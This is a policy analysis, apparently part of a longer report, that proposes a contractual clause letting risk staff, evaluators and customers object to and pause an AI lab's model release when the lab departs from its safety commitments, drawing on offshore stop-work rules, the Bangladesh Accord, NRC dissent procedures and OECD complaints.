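On offshore oil and gas facilities, a worker's objection can stop work before anyone decides whether it is justified. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS)* requires operators to let everyone on the facility, including contractors, stop work that creates an imminent risk of death, serious injury or significant environmental harm. Anyone told to stop must do so immediately. Work can resume once a designated person on the facility decides that the danger does not exist or has passed. That person must record the decision in writing.

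A missing safety test would rarely count as an imminent danger, so a similar rule for AI labs would need a different trigger. It also matters who can restart the work. Offshore, the operator designates that person. *Bargaining for Stop Work Authority to Prevent Injuries and Save Lives* (Sallman and Engler, 2022), a union guide, describes a stronger version in which work stays stopped until someone has thoroughly investigated the hazard and dealt with it.

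After the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates industrial accidents, recommended that workers on each offshore facility elect safety representatives who could issue enforceable stop-work orders (CSB, *Recommendations Status Change Summary*, 2017). Barab reported in *CSB withdraws Deepwater Horizon worker participation recommendations* (2017) that the board later withdrew the recommendation by three votes to one.

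Workers don't always use their power to stop work. In 2010 the consultancy RAD Group surveyed more than 2,600 employees in 14 countries, many of them in oil and gas. The employees said they had stepped in on only 39% of the unsafe operations they saw, according to a press release reposted in the forum thread *Deepwater Horizon*. A consultancy's press release is weak evidence for the exact figure, but people plausibly hesitate to halt their colleagues' work even when the rules let them.

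### Complaints to OECD contact points

The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, publishes guidelines on responsible business conduct. Each government that has adopted them, including the US government, must run a National Contact Point to receive complaints about companies. A union, a community group or a watchdog such as the Midas Project can complain without showing that it has lost money.

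The contact point can offer mediation and publish a statement, but it can't force the company to take part or change anything. It normally aims to decide within about three months whether to accept a complaint, and the whole process often takes more than a year. OECD Watch, a network of nonprofits, examined 250 complaints in its 2015 report *Remedy Remains Rare*. About 14% had some beneficial result, and only 1% had directly improved conditions for the people harmed.

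| Precedent | Who can start | Who decides | Does the activity wait? | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh Accord | Brands and unions that signed | Steering committee, then arbitrators | Not automatically | 15 and 17 months to settle the two cases |
| NRC's DPOs | Employees and contractors | A senior NRC manager | No | Target of 11 to 21 business days since March 2026 |
| Offshore stop-work rule | Anyone working on the facility | A person the operator designates | Yes, at once | No fixed limit |
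| OECD contact points | Almost any interested party | Nobody can issue a binding decision | No | Often more than a year |

The Accord had the most independent decision-makers, the offshore rule works fastest, and the OECD procedure is open to the most people. A right to object when an AI lab departs from its safety commitments could combine the Accord's arbitration, a pause like the one in the offshore rule, and the NRC's new deadlines.

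### A model clause

The lab could sign the following clause with its outside evaluators and repeat it in its safety framework, which SB 53 would then require the lab to follow. All periods are in calendar days.

1. At least 14 days before releasing a model, the Lab will notify its risk staff, its contracted evaluators and any business customer that has asked for notice. It will tell them which commitments in its safety framework apply to the release and which of these it has not kept.
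2. Any of them may object in writing if they reasonably believe that the Lab has departed from a commitment or is about to. They must name the commitment and give the facts.
3. If a member of the risk staff or an evaluator objects within 7 days of the notice, or of learning about a departure that the notice omitted, the release will wait for a decision. The Lab may still release an urgent safety or security fix.
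4. The Lab will answer within 3 days and give reasons. If the objector disagrees, the Arbitrator will decide within 10 days of the answer, or of the day it was due. The Lab must prove that it has kept the commitment.
5. An independent arbitration body will choose the Arbitrator in advance, for three years. The Arbitrator may inspect any relevant record and dismiss a groundless objection at once. The Arbitrator may order the Lab to keep the commitment, hold back or restrict a model, or correct a public statement.
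6. A change to a commitment applies to a release only if the Lab published the change at least 30 days before the notice was due.
7. The Lab will not punish anyone for objecting in good faith. It will publish a summary of each decision, leaving out trade secrets.
8. Silence, delay, continued work and continued payment waive no claim. Someone who misses the 7 days loses only the automatic wait. Everyone named in paragraph 1 may enforce this clause.

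Paragraph 5 would prevent a delay like the seven months that the Accord's parties spent without a tribunal. Under paragraph 6, the lab can't answer an early objection by deleting the promise in question. It also can't escape the clause by deleting it from the framework, because it has signed a contract with its evaluators.

The burden of proof in paragraph 4 matters when evidence is scarce. Under this clause, to rely on its reading of the disputed line about GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI would have had to prove that the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI might have found it easier to add the safeguards.

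### The clause day by day

The next table shows how the clause would apply to the running example if the lab disclosed the missing test, the researcher objected on the last day, the lab contested her objection and lost, and an outside test took three weeks.

| Date in 2027 | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 February | The lab notifies staff, evaluators and customers that no outsider has tested the model |
| 22 February | The researcher objects, and the release is on hold |
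| 25 February | The lab answers that the test is unnecessary |
| 1 March | The planned release date passes |
| 7 March | The Arbitrator orders the lab to keep its promise |
| 8 March | The outside test begins |
| 29 March | The test ends, and the lab can release the model |

The release is 28 days late. If the lab accepted the objection on 25 February and began the test the next day, it could release the model on 19 March, ten days earlier. If the researcher also objected on the day of the notice and the lab accepted the objection at once, the release would be only about a week late. The lab therefore has a good reason not to fight an objection it expects to lose. It could avoid the delay by booking the test earlier.

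A dishonest notice would make the process slower. Suppose the lab falsely tells everyone that an outsider has tested the model. The researcher sees the launch plan on 22 February, as in the original example, and can still stop the release by objecting that day. If she missed it, the auditor would find the problem in the safety report on 8 March. The lab would have to answer the auditor by 11 March, and the Arbitrator to decide by 21 March.

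By then the model would have been on sale for nearly three weeks. The Arbitrator could order the test and stop the lab from taking new customers until the test was finished. If nobody objected until the business customer checked the lab's promises on 1 June, a decision would be due by 14 June, still three and a half months before the attorney general receives a complaint in the original example.

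Ten days is enough to find out whether anyone ran a test, but it may be too short to decide whether the test was good enough or whether a model is dangerous. So the clause works best for commitments that someone can check against a document, a date or a number.

### Would labs promise less?

A clause that can delay a release would probably lead labs to make weaker commitments, at least at first. It would give them another reason to write "may" instead of "will", because a lab could avoid nearly all risk of delay by promising very little.

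The Accord solved this by setting the same obligations for every brand that signed, so no brand could gain an advantage by promising its suppliers' workers less. Several labs could similarly agree on a short list of commitments, such as an outside test before each major release, and attach the clause only to those. A legislature could also require a minimum list. Each lab could then publish more ambitious goals without risking a pause.

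It would be acceptable for labs to promise somewhat less, because a modest promise that a lab has to keep on release day is more useful to the public than an impressive one it can drop when a competitor gets ahead. But if every lab responded to the clause by removing its testing commitments, the clause would have made things worse, so introducing it without a minimum list of commitments would be risky.

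Labs also have little reason to sign such a clause voluntarily. The brands signed theirs after more than a thousand people had died. Large customers could ask for it, or a state could make it part of a settlement.

### Obstruction, leaked secrets and delay

A rival could buy access to a lab's models, call itself a customer and object to every release. Under paragraph 3 its objections wouldn't stop any of them, because only risk staff and evaluators can trigger the automatic wait. An employee on the risk staff with a grudge could still trigger it. The clause limits the damage by letting the Arbitrator dismiss a groundless objection at once and by protecting only people who object in good faith.

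Experience elsewhere suggests that insiders rarely abuse such powers. The NRC makes thousands of decisions a year, and its staff use the two formal dissent procedures at most about ten times a year. When the US government proposed the offshore stop-work rule, none of the companies that commented raised concerns about disruption or misuse by disgruntled employees, according to Hurwitz, a lawyer who advises energy companies.

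Having few objections can also be a sign of fear. *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (Lochbaum, 2018) reports that in a 2015 survey, only 68% of NRC employees said they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation. If a lab with hundreds of risk staff goes a year without objections, it may have kept its promises, or its staff may have been afraid to complain.

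Secrets are easier to protect, because everyone who can trigger a pause already works under a confidentiality agreement, and the Arbitrator could sign one too. The Accord's tribunal kept the brands' names confidential and published redacted versions of its orders. That would be too much secrecy for AI labs, since customers need to know which lab broke a promise. A published summary could name the lab and the missing test without revealing anything about the model's design.

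A four-week wait could delay a model that helps doctors or finds security flaws, and a competitor might take the lab's customers in the meantime. The NRC's reforms were partly a response to similar complaints about slow dissent procedures. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) argued that the agency must hear differing views "without consuming disproportionate resources".

*Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), an earlier NRC review, found that senior managers wanted to keep the procedures open to every kind of objection and match the effort spent on each one to its importance. The Arbitrator could sensibly do the same. If a lab finished a promised evaluation three days late, the Arbitrator could let the release go ahead and order the lab to publish a correction, but if the lab had skipped the evaluation, the release would have to wait.

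### How many people should be able to object?

Governor Gavin Newsom requested *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* before the state passed SB 53. The report (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) says that extending whistleblower protection to contractors and third parties may strengthen accountability but also costs more, because labs may need extra reporting channels and legal arrangements.

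SB 53 leaves contractors out, but including them looks manageable. The NRC accepts DPOs from contractors and can pay for the time they spend preparing one, and the offshore rule also covers contractors. An evaluator with a team inside the lab already has a contact there, so the lab would hardly need a new channel for the evaluator's objections.

Including the public is much harder. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) argues that people affected by frontier AI have no practical way to contest labs' decisions. He borrows a test from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that nobody should have uncontrolled power to interfere in other people's lives. Rost compares six ways of governing AI and rates labs' voluntary commitments the worst, "failing" on four of six criteria. He writes that no outside body could object or demand a justification when Anthropic revised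 its safety policy in May 2025.

Rost acknowledges that the grades are one author's judgement. He understates California law by describing SB 53 as a reporting requirement, but his main point still holds because members of the public can't enforce the statute themselves. The model clause wouldn't satisfy him either, because it gives rights to people who work for the lab, test its models or pay for them, and most of the people a dangerous model could harm do none of these things.

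The Accord included the people at risk by giving unions the right to enforce it. No union represents everyone whom an AI model might affect, but a legislature could let the attorney general choose one or two nonprofits to receive notices and object on the public's behalf. The nonprofits would have to accept confidentiality terms, and their objections would go to the Arbitrator but would not automatically stop a release. In the running example, such a group could have objected on 15 February, two weeks before the model went on sale and seven and a half months before the attorney general heard about it.
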